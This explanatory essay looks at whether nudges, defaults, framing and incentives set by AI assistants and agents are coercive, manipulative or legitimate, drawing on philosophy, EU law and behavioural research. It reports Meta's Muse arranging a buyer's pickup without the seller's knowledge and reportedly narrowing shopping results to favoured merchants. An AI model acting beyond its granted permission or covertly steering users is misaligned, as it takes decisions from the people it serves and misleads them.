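# Nudges and defaults set by AI systems: can influence without coercion last and be legitimate?

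## What are nudges, defaults, framing and incentives, and what changes when an AI sets them?

Choice architecture is the way someone presents options to a person who has to choose. It includes which options the person sees, their order and wording, and what happens if the person does nothing. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and governments soon took it up; the British Cabinet Office opened a "Nudge Unit" in 2010. AI systems now do a good deal of this arranging when they rank search results, answer shopping questions and, as personal agents, book and pay for things. The question is whether such influence can keep working, and stay acceptable to the people it affects, without force or threats.

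### The basic terms

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as "any aspect of choice architecture that alters people's behaviour in a predictable way without ...". A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Their standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. They expect more customers to take fruit, even though the cake costs the same and is only slightly further away. Banning the cake or doubling its price would not be a nudge.

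A default is the outcome a person gets by making no active choice. An employer who enrols new staff in the pension scheme unless they fill in a form to leave has made saving the default, while one who waits for staff to sign up has made not saving the default. Both have set a default, even if they didn't think of it that way, because something has to happen to staff who do nothing. An employer comes closest to avoiding a default by requiring an active choice, such as a form that can't be submitted until the person ticks a box.

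Framing means describing the same options in different words or against a different point of comparison. A petrol station that charges less for cash than for cards can call the difference a cash discount or a card surcharge, but the prices are the same either way.

An incentive is a reward or penalty attached to an option, such as the deposit that a shop refunds on an empty bottle. Thaler and Sunstein's wording excludes incentives because of where the idea of nudging came from. *‘Hypernudge’*, by the legal scholar Yeung (2016), recounts that it grew out of psychology experiments in which people departed from the perfectly calculating decision-maker of economic models. That decision-maker would respond to the bottle deposit but ignore the position of the fruit, which is the kind of influence the word nudge refers to.

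Incentives are the other main way to influence people without threats, and real products usually combine them with nudges. An assistant can recommend a contract, make it the default and mention a small credit for staying in one message, and a customer who stays has responded to some mixture of the three. The definition also leaves the line between nudges and incentives vague, since "significantly" could mean almost anything from a few cents to a month's rent.

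Two more terms describe designs that work against the person. Sludge is friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want. For example, a gym might sign up members online in a minute but accept cancellations only by post. A dark pattern is an interface that deceives people into decisions against their own interests. Ariobumi's *From Nudge to Hypernudge* gives the example of Amazon Prime. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of using deceptive screens to steer shoppers into the subscription and of making it difficult to cancel. The two terms overlap, since making cancellation difficult is also sludge, but an honest twelve-page form can be sludge without being a dark pattern.

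### Three routes from an AI system to a choice

The personal agents on sale in late 2026 influence their users through settings, answers and actions. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on 29 September, and *Introducing dots* presented them as "always-on agents". They schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and help with budgets, according to CBS News in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Meta had launched a rival, Muse, earlier that month, which books, buys and negotiates for its user, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*.

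Settings and pre-selected options are the most familiar route, because they work like the pension form. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that dots became available in eligible business workspaces on 18 November 2026 unless the workspace's administrator opted out. The administrator is the one who faces that default. An employee who discovers in late November that she can create a dot has that option because OpenAI made it the default and her administrator didn't opt out, though she still has to create the dot herself. Other OpenAI features differ in whether they start on or off. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list ChatGPT for Word as enabled by default from 1 October, while the option to publish ChatGPT-built websites to the public stays off until an administrator enables it.

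Permissions are settings too, and they matter more because they determine how much an agent may later do without asking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels. ChatGPT can ask before everything, read from connected apps without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, or take all supported actions without asking. The low-risk level applies when no account, workspace, app or connection policy overrides it, which seems to make it the default. The most permissive level is not on the standard account-wide menu, and a user who wants it may find it only under an individual app or account. This is choice architecture, because OpenAI offers the option but makes it harder to find.

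An assistant can also influence users less visibly, through the answer itself. What it lists, leaves out or puts first shapes what the user goes on to consider. Search engines already did this. Yeung notes that searchers are free to look through hundreds of thousands of ranked pages but in practice visit those on the first page or two of results. An assistant's answer is shorter still, and often comes with no further results to look through.

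Meta's shopping agent, Muse, is one example, although the evidence is second-hand. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) relies on an instruction file reported by State of Brand. Under those instructions, Muse checks at most three web stores per request and favours well-known merchants for its top five picks, and only items from Meta's own catalogue can be bought inside the chat. If the file is accurate, someone who asks Muse for headphones may never learn that a fourth store sells them for less. The buyer is free to open a browser and shop elsewhere. But a nudge is supposed to be easy to avoid, and buyers cannot easily avoid an omission they don't know about.

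The newest route is action, where the agent does something unless the user tells it otherwise. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday uses, including one in which a television drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot notices the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that this work is read-only. Purchases through Wallet, a payment feature that OpenAI opened to US Plus subscribers in December, also need the user's approval, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). In these cases, dots gather information automatically but wait for a person before taking the consequential step.

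That line is not always where the user expects it. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026), drawing on the Guardian, describes a case from late September. Matt Robb, a Toronto man selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, had left on a setting that allowed Muse to reply to messages. Muse arranged for a buyer to come to his building without Robb's knowledge. Robb was out, and the buyer left empty-handed after waiting about 20 minutes. Robb had expected Muse to ask him again before any visit. This is one anecdote and gives no idea how often such things happen, but it shows how an AI system can use permission to reply to messages to make an appointment as well.

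The action route also does not fit the older theory well. Yeung separates automated decisions, where a machine issues the outcome with no human step beyond entering data, from decision guidance, where the machine suggests and the person decides. She classes automated decisions as a coercive kind of design and guidance as a kind of nudge. Robb's pickup was neither, because he did not decide on it but could have changed a setting beforehand. It is more natural to treat an agent's actions under a standing permission as defaults, since they are what happens when the person does nothing. The research on defaults then applies to them.

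Piumsomboon (2026) makes a similar division in *Self++*, a design framework for headsets and glasses that alter what the wearer sees. The framework separates an AI system's roles into choice architect, advisor and "agentic worker". The worker role has the strictest requirements. The system proposes an action, the person approves it, and it must be possible to undo the action.

### What a printed form could not do

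Defaults, order and wording are not new, since paper forms have all three. But a paper form is the same for everyone and does not change after it is printed.

Yeung coined the word hypernudge for influence that lacks those limits. Her comparison is between a speed hump and the directions in Google Maps. Neither compels the driver, who can take the hump at speed or ignore the suggested turn. The hump, however, stays as it is, while Google Maps works out a new suggestion from the car's new position and the current traffic. Three flows of data keep such a system adjusting:

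- The person's own behaviour changes what that person sees next.
- Data about the person goes back to the designer, who can store it and use it for something else.
- Trends across the whole population change what each individual sees.

A system that continually adjusts to individuals can avoid some errors of fixed designs, such as a speed hump that slows ambulances along with everyone else, or a pension default that suits most staff but is wrong for some. The same information about individuals would let a designer find the presentation that a particular person is least likely to object to. Ariobumi, following the behavioural scientist Stuart Mills, adds that the technology is easily hidden from the person it works on. Yeung called hypernudges extremely powerful, but she inferred this from how they work, and in 2016 she was considering search engines, news feeds and maps. Measurements are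 needed to establish how strongly today's AI systems steer people.

Few of her examples involved conversation. Unlike a form, a chatbot can ask why someone hesitates and then describe the same option in words that address that worry, so it can frame the choice differently for each person. Its reply also depends on the user's earlier interactions and inferred preferences, as in Ariobumi's example of a request for the best hiking shoes. Two neighbours who ask about shoes may get different lists and not find that odd, whereas if they received the same pension form, they could compare copies and see what the employer is pushing. If a company sold places in the answer, the user would have trouble telling advice from promotion. Constantin reported that Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising, which suggests that the company knows people worry about this.

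Scale also changes. Yeung compares a speed hump, which acts on one or two cars at a time, with a single change at Facebook, which can reach millions of people at once. In one notorious experiment, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to find out whether the emotions they saw changed what they posted. Concentration matters as much as size. If a thousand employers each design a pension form, they will make different mistakes, and some will cancel out. If one company sets the default for everybody, its mistake pushes everyone in the same direction. But that company can also correct the mistake overnight, and a regulator has only one company to deal with.

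### The claim, and an example

The claim has three parts. The first is that AI systems can use defaults, framing and incentives to influence what people do without coercion, meaning without threats that make the alternatives worse than people are entitled to expect. The second is that this influence lasts, both in a single person whose behaviour or attitude it changed (persistence) and in an arrangement among many people that continues even though some opt out (collective stability). The third is that the influence stays legitimate, meaning that whoever exerts it has the standing to do so in this way. Legitimacy is different from whether people put up with the influence.

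Whether a nudge or default lasts is a separate question from whether it is legitimate. A default might last for years because nobody notices it and so nobody objects, in which case its survival would not be evidence that it is legitimate. Even an open and popular nudge might stop working within a month.

Suppose an AI assistant renews the electricity contracts of 1,000 households. Each contract can have a fixed-price tariff, where the price per unit stays the same for the whole term, or a variable-price tariff, where it rises and falls. If they thought about it, 700 households would prefer the fixed price and 300 the variable one. Every household can choose either tariff, and nobody threatens them. The company behind the assistant must decide which tariff the renewal message mentions first, how it describes the two, whether either comes with a credit, and whether the assistant signs before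 or after a household replies. Because the old contracts run out on a set date, the company must also decide what happens to households that never reply.

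## When does influence become manipulation or coercion?

The company that renews the 1,000 electricity contracts could steer a household towards one tariff by ticking that tariff's box in advance, paying people to accept it, or cutting off anyone who refuses. Most people would find cutting customers off worse than ticking a box, but it is harder to say where coercion begins, or whether the ticked box already counts as manipulation. Philosophers have given fairly exact but conflicting answers to both questions.

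### Nozick's conditions for coercion

Most of the modern debate starts from a 1969 essay on coercion by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that he will evict her if she complains to the council about the damp. On Nozick's account, slightly simplified, he has coerced her into keeping quiet only if all of the following are true:

1. He threatens to do something if she complains, and knows that he is making a threat.
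2. The threat of eviction makes complaining substantially less attractive to her than complaining would have been without it.
3. He makes the threat in order to stop her complaining, and he means her to realise it.
4. She does not complain.
5. The threat is part of her reason for not complaining.
6. She believes that eviction would leave her worse off, and he believes that she believes it.

If the tenant complains anyway, the landlord has tried to coerce her and failed. According to E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?*, critics have focused on the requirement that the attempt succeed and on the requirements about the victim's state of mind.

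Nozick also distinguished coercion from lack of freedom. A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives two of his examples. If the police will catch and punish a man for robbing a bank, but he doesn't know this, he is not free to rob it, although nobody has coerced him. A bluffer who could never have carried out his threat coerces the person who believes him, even though that person was free to do what the bluffer warned against.

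The would-be robber has something in common with a shopper whose assistant leaves out the cheapest store. The shopper has lost an option in practice, but nobody has threatened him and he doesn't know that anything is missing. Nobody can be coerced in Nozick's sense without being aware of it. Critics often complain that people don't notice defaults and rankings, so if these methods wrong anyone, the wrong is usually something other than coercion.

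Threats also differ from warnings. If a household's old contract runs out on Friday whatever anyone does, an assistant that mentions the date is giving a warning. If the company chose Friday to frighten people into signing, the same message is closer to a threat. The household would need to know the company's reasons to tell the two apart.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Nozick's conditions are useful only if we can tell a threat from an offer. To distinguish them, he compared the proposal with a baseline, which is how things would have gone without it. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer if refusing would leave them at the baseline and accepting would make them better off. Scott Anderson observes in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that most later accounts kept a comparison of this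 kind.

But the baseline can be chosen in more than one way. In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a particular job. The slave would normally be beaten anyway, so this is an offer relative to the normal course of events. But the owner has no right to beat him at all, so relative to what morality requires, it is a threat to beat him unless he does the job.

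Nozick thought the owner was making a threat. He held that when the normal and moral baselines differ, the right one is whichever the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers the moral one, under which he isn't beaten. The rule also applies to a drug dealer who has always sold to an addict for money and now refuses to sell unless the addict beats somebody up. Morally the dealer shouldn't be selling, but the addict prefers the normal course of events, so the dealer is also making a threat.

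Critics objected that it seems strange to let the recipient's wishes settle the matter. The normal baseline has problems too. A second handout, *Coercion* (2026), describes one from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. If departing from the usual course of events were enough to make a proposal a threat, every price rise would be a threat.

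Alan Wertheimer avoided this result in his 1987 book *Coercion*, which draws heavily on court cases. He held that a proposal coerces people if it leaves them no reasonable alternative to giving in and the proposer was wrong to make it. Whether it was wrong depends on a moral baseline, meaning what the proposer owes the other person. The merchant does nothing wrong, since customers have no right to last year's prices, but the owner wrongs the slave, who has a right not to be beaten.

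The moral baseline seems better for commercial services, where terms change all the time, and it fits the usual definition of coercion, which depends on what people are entitled to expect. But we can't use it to identify coercion without first knowing what people owe each other. Two people who disagree about whether a company owes its users continued access to a free assistant will also disagree about whether a message about withdrawing it is a threat, and the wording of the message won't settle it. The moral baseline also oddly implies that a state doesn't coerce burglars by threatening to jail them, since burglars have no right to burgle unpunished, though many people would rather call that justified coercion.

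### When does an incentive become coercive or exploitative?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that an incentive could sometimes be coercive, even though it normally adds an option and takes none away. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving operation if the child's mother becomes his mistress. She has no claim on his money, and if she refuses, she is no worse off than before. Feinberg still called the offer coercive, because the millionaire uses her desperation to control what she does.

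Others prefer to call such cases exploitation, meaning one side takes unfair advantage of the other even if both gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* includes a similar puzzle, in which a passer-by could easily save a drowning woman but demands an exorbitant fee first. If she has a right to his help, he is threatening to withhold something he owes her; otherwise, he has neither threatened nor coerced her. According to another note there, Frankfurt once required that a victim of coercion depend on the coercer for something she needs and that the coercer exploit that dependence. The drowning woman clearly depends on the passer-by.

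David Zimmerman drew the line differently in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), by asking who is responsible for the lack of alternatives. Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island, and then offers him badly paid work. The man is better off taking the job than starving, but Zimmerman counted the offer as coercive because the owner had kept him from staying at home, which he would have much preferred. If a second factory owner already on the island offers the same wage but had no part in the kidnapping, he exploits the man without coercing him. This distinction applies well to technology companies. A firm that blocks its users from moving to a rival is in a different position from one that happens to have no rivals, even if their contracts are identical.

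In *Strings Attached* (2012), the political theorist Ruth Grant objected to judging incentives only as trades. She defined an incentive strictly as a bonus that someone adds on purpose to change what people choose, which excludes wages and deserved rewards. She treated incentives as a form of power, alongside persuasion and force, and asked whether their purpose is legitimate, whether people can respond voluntarily, and how they affect the character of those involved. Her cases include plea bargains and paying children to learn.

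By these standards, a €40 credit for switching to a tariff that suits the household looks harmless. The same credit is harder to defend if the company targets households that are behind on their bills, because they can least afford to turn it down. If the company pays it only to people who accept the assistant's choice without opening the comparison page, it rewards them for not checking. This would not count as coercion, since everyone remains free to look.

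### Four accounts of manipulation

Manipulation usually means influence that works neither by threats nor by giving people good reasons. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it, and each account suggests a different remedy.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. This definition fits a ranking that quietly favours the seller with the highest commission, and it suggests that disclosure would largely fix the problem. But some manipulation is open. When a father says "don't worry about me, I'll spend Christmas alone", his daughter may see what he is doing and resent it, yet still cancel her holiday.

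In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle argues that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain norms, as the manipulator understands them. Beliefs should fit the evidence, for example, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. A salesman who sincerely shares a customer's exaggerated fear of price rises is therefore mistaken rather than manipulative. Nagging is harder for this view to explain. A man who asks his flatmate twenty times to lend him her car may get it because she wants a quiet evening. She believes nothing false, and her wish for peace is reasonable, yet many people would say that he manipulated her.

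Sunstein, in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), instead called an attempt to influence people manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection. A stranger who shouts to make a pedestrian jump out of the way of a bus does not engage the pedestrian's reflection at all, but nobody would call that manipulation. One can rescue the definition by arguing that "sufficiently" means very little in an emergency, but then what counts as manipulation depends mostly on how we interpret that word.

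Conversation with an AI system raises another problem for Sunstein's account. In her master's thesis, *AI-Nudging and Individual Autonomy*, Fritzen (2023) argues that AI can shape slow, deliberate thinking as well as quick reactions, often without the person noticing. She gives no measurements to support this. For example, a chatbot could keep a customer thinking hard for ten minutes about true facts that all favour the variable tariff. The customer would have reflected far more than someone who clicked past a ticked box, but could still have good reason to feel manipulated.

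Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) offers what may be the most useful account of manipulation for AI systems. Klenk argued that manipulators are careless, in that they choose how to get someone to do something without caring whether the method helps that person see the reasons for doing it. They need not hide the method or intend the person to make a mistake. This is a fairly good description of a company that tests fifty renewal messages and keeps whichever sells most. But the account misses some cases. If a doctor makes up a story about a patient's death so that a smoker will grasp how dangerous smoking is, she manipulates him even though she cares very much that he sees the reasons to quit.

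Each of the four accounts needs some repair to survive its counterexample, so it would be unwise to judge a product by any one of them alone. They also imply different remedies. If concealment makes a ranking manipulative, the company can fix it by labelling it. A label changes little if the fault is carelessness, because the company still chose the ranking without regard to whether it helps anybody decide.

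### Can a nudge threaten control more than a law does?

The best-known argument against the idea that nudges are gentle is Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch's *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010). They granted that a nudge leaves people's options almost untouched, but argued that it can reduce their control over their own evaluations and deliberation. For this reason they thought that shaping choices could threaten control more than open constraint does. A driver who faces a fine for speeding knows that the fine is meant to influence her and can disagree with it, vote against it, or pay it, while someone whose choice depends on the order of a list may never learn that the order affected it.

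In *Governing by Nudging*, Bresciani and Zullo (2026) argue that people are less likely to notice nudges than fines or regulations. Even people who notice a feature of their surroundings often can't tell whether somebody put it there on purpose. Bresciani and Zullo conclude that when a state nudges people in an area that constitutional rights protect, it should have to justify the nudge as an interference with those rights.

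Thaler and Sunstein's standard reply is that some arrangement is unavoidable. The food in a cafeteria has to be in some order, and even an order nobody thought about influences people. This is a good answer for cafeterias, but it is weaker when a company adjusts the order for each customer according to what that customer is least likely to resist, because the company doesn't have to choose the order that way.

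A second reply accepts that control matters and defines an influence as preserving freedom of choice only if the person could resist it fairly easily if they wanted to. Bresciani and Zullo call this condition "substantial noncontrol" and take it from the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp. This answers Hausman and Welch for any influence that meets the condition, but whether a given default or ranking meets it is a question of fact, and showing that other options are still available doesn't settle it. People also need some way to find out about the influence, which is one reason defenders of nudging often insist that it should be public.

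### Four ways to renew an electricity contract

The accounts are easier to compare on the same cases. Assume that the company earns more when a household takes the variable tariff, and that it uses one of these methods:

- **Pre-ticked tariff:** The renewal page shows the variable tariff already ticked, and one click changes it.
- **Discount:** A household that accepts the assistant's pick gets a €40 credit.
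- **Losing the service:** A household may refuse the pick, but then it loses the assistant altogether, including the unrelated jobs the assistant does.
- **Sole provider:** No other company can supply the household, which must accept the terms or go without electricity.

| Account | Pre-ticked tariff | Discount | Losing the service | Sole provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | No threat | Offer | Threat, since households normally keep the assistant | Threat if households have a right to better terms, otherwise an offer |
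| Wertheimer | No coercion | No coercion | Coercion if households have a right to the assistant and no reasonable alternative | Coercion if households have a right to better terms |
| Grant | No bonus to judge | Acceptable if it has a legitimate purpose, is easy to refuse and does not corrupt | A penalty, not a bonus | No bonus to judge |
| Susser and colleagues | Manipulative if it relies on people not noticing | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
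| Noggle | Manipulative if meant to mislead, for instance by passing as advice | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Sunstein | Manipulative to some degree | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Klenk | Manipulative if the company picked it only because it sells | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Hausman and Welch | Reduces control over deliberation | Leaves control intact | Constrains openly | Constrains openly |

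Several of these verdicts depend on details, such as why the company pre-ticked the box. If it had ticked the fixed tariff because 700 of the 1,000 households would prefer that on reflection, and had said so on the page, Klenk's objection would disappear and Noggle's probably would too. Sunstein's would only weaken, because households that never read the page would still end up with the tariff without having thought about it.

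The discount looks innocent in every row only if it is a real discount. Suppose the company raises everyone's price by €40, then returns the money to households that accept the pick. Households that refuse now pay €40 more than before. Measured against the normal baseline, that is a penalty for refusing. On Wertheimer's view, it is a worse offer, like the merchant's, unless the old contract promised the old price. If the company also advertises the credit as a gift, it is trying to give people a false belief, which is manipulation on Noggle's account.

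Nozick and Wertheimer disagree about the household that stands to lose its assistant. Under Nozick's rule, the company's message is a threat because the household has the assistant today and would like to keep it. Wertheimer would call it a threat if the household had paid for a year in advance, because the company would be threatening to take away something it owes. He would not if the household were using a free trial, because the company would only be declining to keep providing something for free, however inconvenient that is. Neither case is manipulation under any of the accounts of manipulation, because the household understands exactly what is happening.

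Whether a sole provider coerces its customers by setting harsh terms depends on the product. EU law gives households a right to an electricity supply at reasonable prices, so a supplier that withheld power to extract unfair terms would be threatening them on Wertheimer's view as well as Nozick's. People have no comparable right to an AI assistant, so a company that was the only one to offer a good assistant could set harsh terms without coercing anybody, though Zimmerman would reconsider if the company had kept competitors out. The company might still be exploiting its customers, much as the passer-by exploits the drowning woman.

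An assistant can therefore manipulate people without making any threats, so showing that its influence is free of coercion does not rule out manipulation. It can also coerce people while being completely open about what it is doing.

### Where EU law draws the line

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits some manipulation outright. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory records. The 2024 text of Article 5(1)(a), available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has the following elements:

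- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques that people are not conscious of, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
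- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU AI Act's ban applies only when a system meets every condition, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. One of its examples is a chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a page on an unofficial reference site, notes that the ban does not automatically cover a news feed tuned to hold people's attention. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter II* on the same site.

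The wording of Article 5(1)(a) overlaps with several of the philosophers' accounts. Subliminal techniques are a form of hidden influence, deception is Noggle's clearest case, and an impaired ability to decide is close to Sunstein's concern. But the article also requires significant harm, which none of them made a condition of manipulation. A ticked box that costs a household €60 a year would probably not meet that requirement. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban might help a household in serious debt, but it also requires significant harm. Article 5(1)(a) largely doesn't cover open threats, because a company that plainly tells its users to accept or leave is not deceiving them.

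The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, adopted on 4 February 2025, are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets these bans. Under the guidelines, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot should take precautions against harmful manipulation before release, such as technical safeguards, restrictions on use and giving users control. Companies may experiment with manipulative techniques while they develop a product, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as trying out renewal messages on actual customers. The guidelines also stress that a system the AI Act permits may still break other EU law.

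For most everyday steering, that other law is consumer law. The Consumer Rights Directive lets buyers reclaim extra payments that they agreed to only by leaving a box ticked, although the rule concerns extras on top of the main price and might not cover a choice between two tariffs. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans aggressive selling, including coercion and "undue influence", which means using a position of power over consumers to pressure them. The household that would lose its assistant has a better chance under this ban than under the AI Act.

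On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a Digital Fairness Act, which is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions when the proposal came out, and that the rules would apply only 12 months after the act entered into force. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would bind every trader with an online interface, and its wording does not mention significant harm. It could therefore cover a pre-ticked tariff that falls outside the AI Act.

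The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a decision that consumer law protects. Pressure on a household to stay with its assistant would then matter even if the household bought nothing new. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this clarification in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. They also approve of the recognition that people can become vulnerable through their circumstances, not only because of their age or a disability.

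Article 26 deals with AI agents that sign contracts. On first use, consumers would have to actively choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, such as those above a maximum price, or none, and they could change their choice at any time. Whatever they chose, if the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (William Fry, Legal 500, 2026) describes this as a duty of loyalty. An agent funded by subscriptions could sign by itself, but one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. For example, if an electricity supplier paid the assistant's provider for each renewal, the assistant could not sign for a household that did not respond, even if the household had given permission earlier. Article 26 does not cover financial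 services, so it would not protect someone whose agent arranges a loan.

The proposal is softer on features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that companies would mostly just have to let people turn these features off. She advises European Digital Rights, a group that campaigned for stricter rules. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Yet among the respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted people to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that companies will use the off switch as a defence against the general ban on manipulation, and she wants the proposal to state that a feature can be unlawful even when people can turn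 it off.

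## How do defaults and framing change choices, and by how much?

Suppose the electricity company makes the fixed-price tariff the default for its 1,000 households and keeps the variable tariff on the page at the same price. A default like this usually affects what people choose, although it should make no difference to anyone who knows what they want. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can apply to the same person.

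### Why people keep the default

One explanation for why defaults influence choices is that switching takes effort. A household has to compare two tariffs and fill in a form, which may not be worth an evening if the difference is a few euros. Whoever designs the form decides how much effort that takes. In Chile, for example, people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later they needed a notarised statement (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019, *When and why defaults influence decisions*).

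Inattention also keeps people on the default. A household that never opens the renewal message doesn't compare its options, so it gets the default even if switching would save it hundreds of euros. A second message might help this household, but a shorter form won't.

People also read defaults as advice. A new employee whose pension contribution starts at 5% may assume that her employer thinks 5% is sensible. The default works as advice only if she trusts her employer, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. The implied recommendation could be stronger when an AI assistant sets the default, since people often go to an assistant for advice.

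Finally, people compare the alternatives with the default. A household that starts with the fixed tariff sees switching to the variable one as giving up protection against price rises. If it starts with the variable tariff, it sees switching as giving up the chance of low winter bills. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, so in both cases the household is more likely to keep the tariff it has.

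It is hard to say whether defaults work mainly by implying a recommendation, saving effort or seeming like the status quo. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate 58 sets of default data for how far each design would do each of these. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw a recommendation or a status quo, but effort made no measurable difference. Effort may still matter, because the coders were judging from descriptions and hardly any of the experiments deliberately made the default harder to leave. By contrast, a broader meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), found that interventions that changed how much effort an action took had about two and a half times the average effect of those that tried to attract attention.

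### A simple model of the renewal

Effort and inattention are easy to put into numbers. Assume that a household leaves the default only if it notices the choice and would gain more from switching than switching costs. If a share *a* of households are inattentive, and a share *F* of the attentive ones would gain less than the cost, then the share of households that stay with a default they don't prefer is:

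*s* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *F*

Suppose that 30% of households are inattentive and that switching takes time and trouble worth €20. Suppose also that, among households that would prefer the other tariff, the gain from switching is spread evenly between €0 and €100, so a fifth would gain less than €20. Then *s* is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%.

Of the 1,000 households, 700 prefer the fixed tariff and 300 the variable one. If the fixed tariff is the default, the 700 keep it and so do 44% of the 300, for a total of 832 households (83.2%). If the variable tariff is the default, only the 56% of the 700 who switch get the fixed tariff, which is 392 households (39.2%). At the same prices, 440 more households end up on the fixed tariff when the company makes it the default.

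The gap between the two results is 44 percentage points, the same as the share who stay put. In this model, the gap would still be 44 points if the households were split 500 to 500 or 900 to 100. The size of a default effect therefore measures how many people stay put, not which tariff they like.

The model also lets us estimate the effect of each remedy separately. If switching were free, 30% would still stay, because they never looked. If everyone paid attention but switching still cost €20, 20% would stay. A company could keep 72% of people by raising the cost to €60, for instance by accepting changes only by phone.

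Attentive households that keep an unwanted default would have gained €10 on average by switching, less than the €20 it costs to switch. Inattentive households that keep one miss out on €50 on average. Including what switchers spend, the total loss is €19,320 when the variable tariff is the default and €8,280 when the fixed one is. The fixed tariff is the better default by this measure, though it still leaves 90 inattentive households on a tariff they wouldn't have picked.

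The model leaves out the implied recommendation and the point of comparison. A crude way to include them is to assume they make staying feel €10 more attractive. Attentive households then stay unless they would gain more than €30, and the share who stay rises from 44% to 51%. A harder problem is that the model assumes every household has a settled preference, when many people have never thought about which kind of tariff they want.

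### Framing and the disease problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. They described the programmes to one group in terms of lives saved:

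- **Programme A:** 200 people will be saved.
- **Programme B:** there is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be saved.

In this group, 72% chose the certain option and 28% the gamble. A second group got the same programmes described in terms of deaths:

- **Programme C:** 400 people will die.
- **Programme D:** there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will die.

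Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, and 78% gambled. Yet A and C are the same programme, because saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, and B and D are also the same.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the reversal to what people compare the outcome with. The first description leads people to compare it with everyone dying, so each survivor is a gain. The second leads them to compare it with nobody dying, so each death is a loss. Each additional life saved or lost affects how people feel a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain option looks better than a one-third chance of saving everyone. But 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 certain deaths.

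The two groups may have understood the question differently. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), the psychologist David Mandel argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". When he specified that the numbers were exact, the framing effect disappeared. If he is right, the wording changed what people believed about the programmes as well as how they felt about them. A company that used such a frame would then be closer to making a misleading statement.

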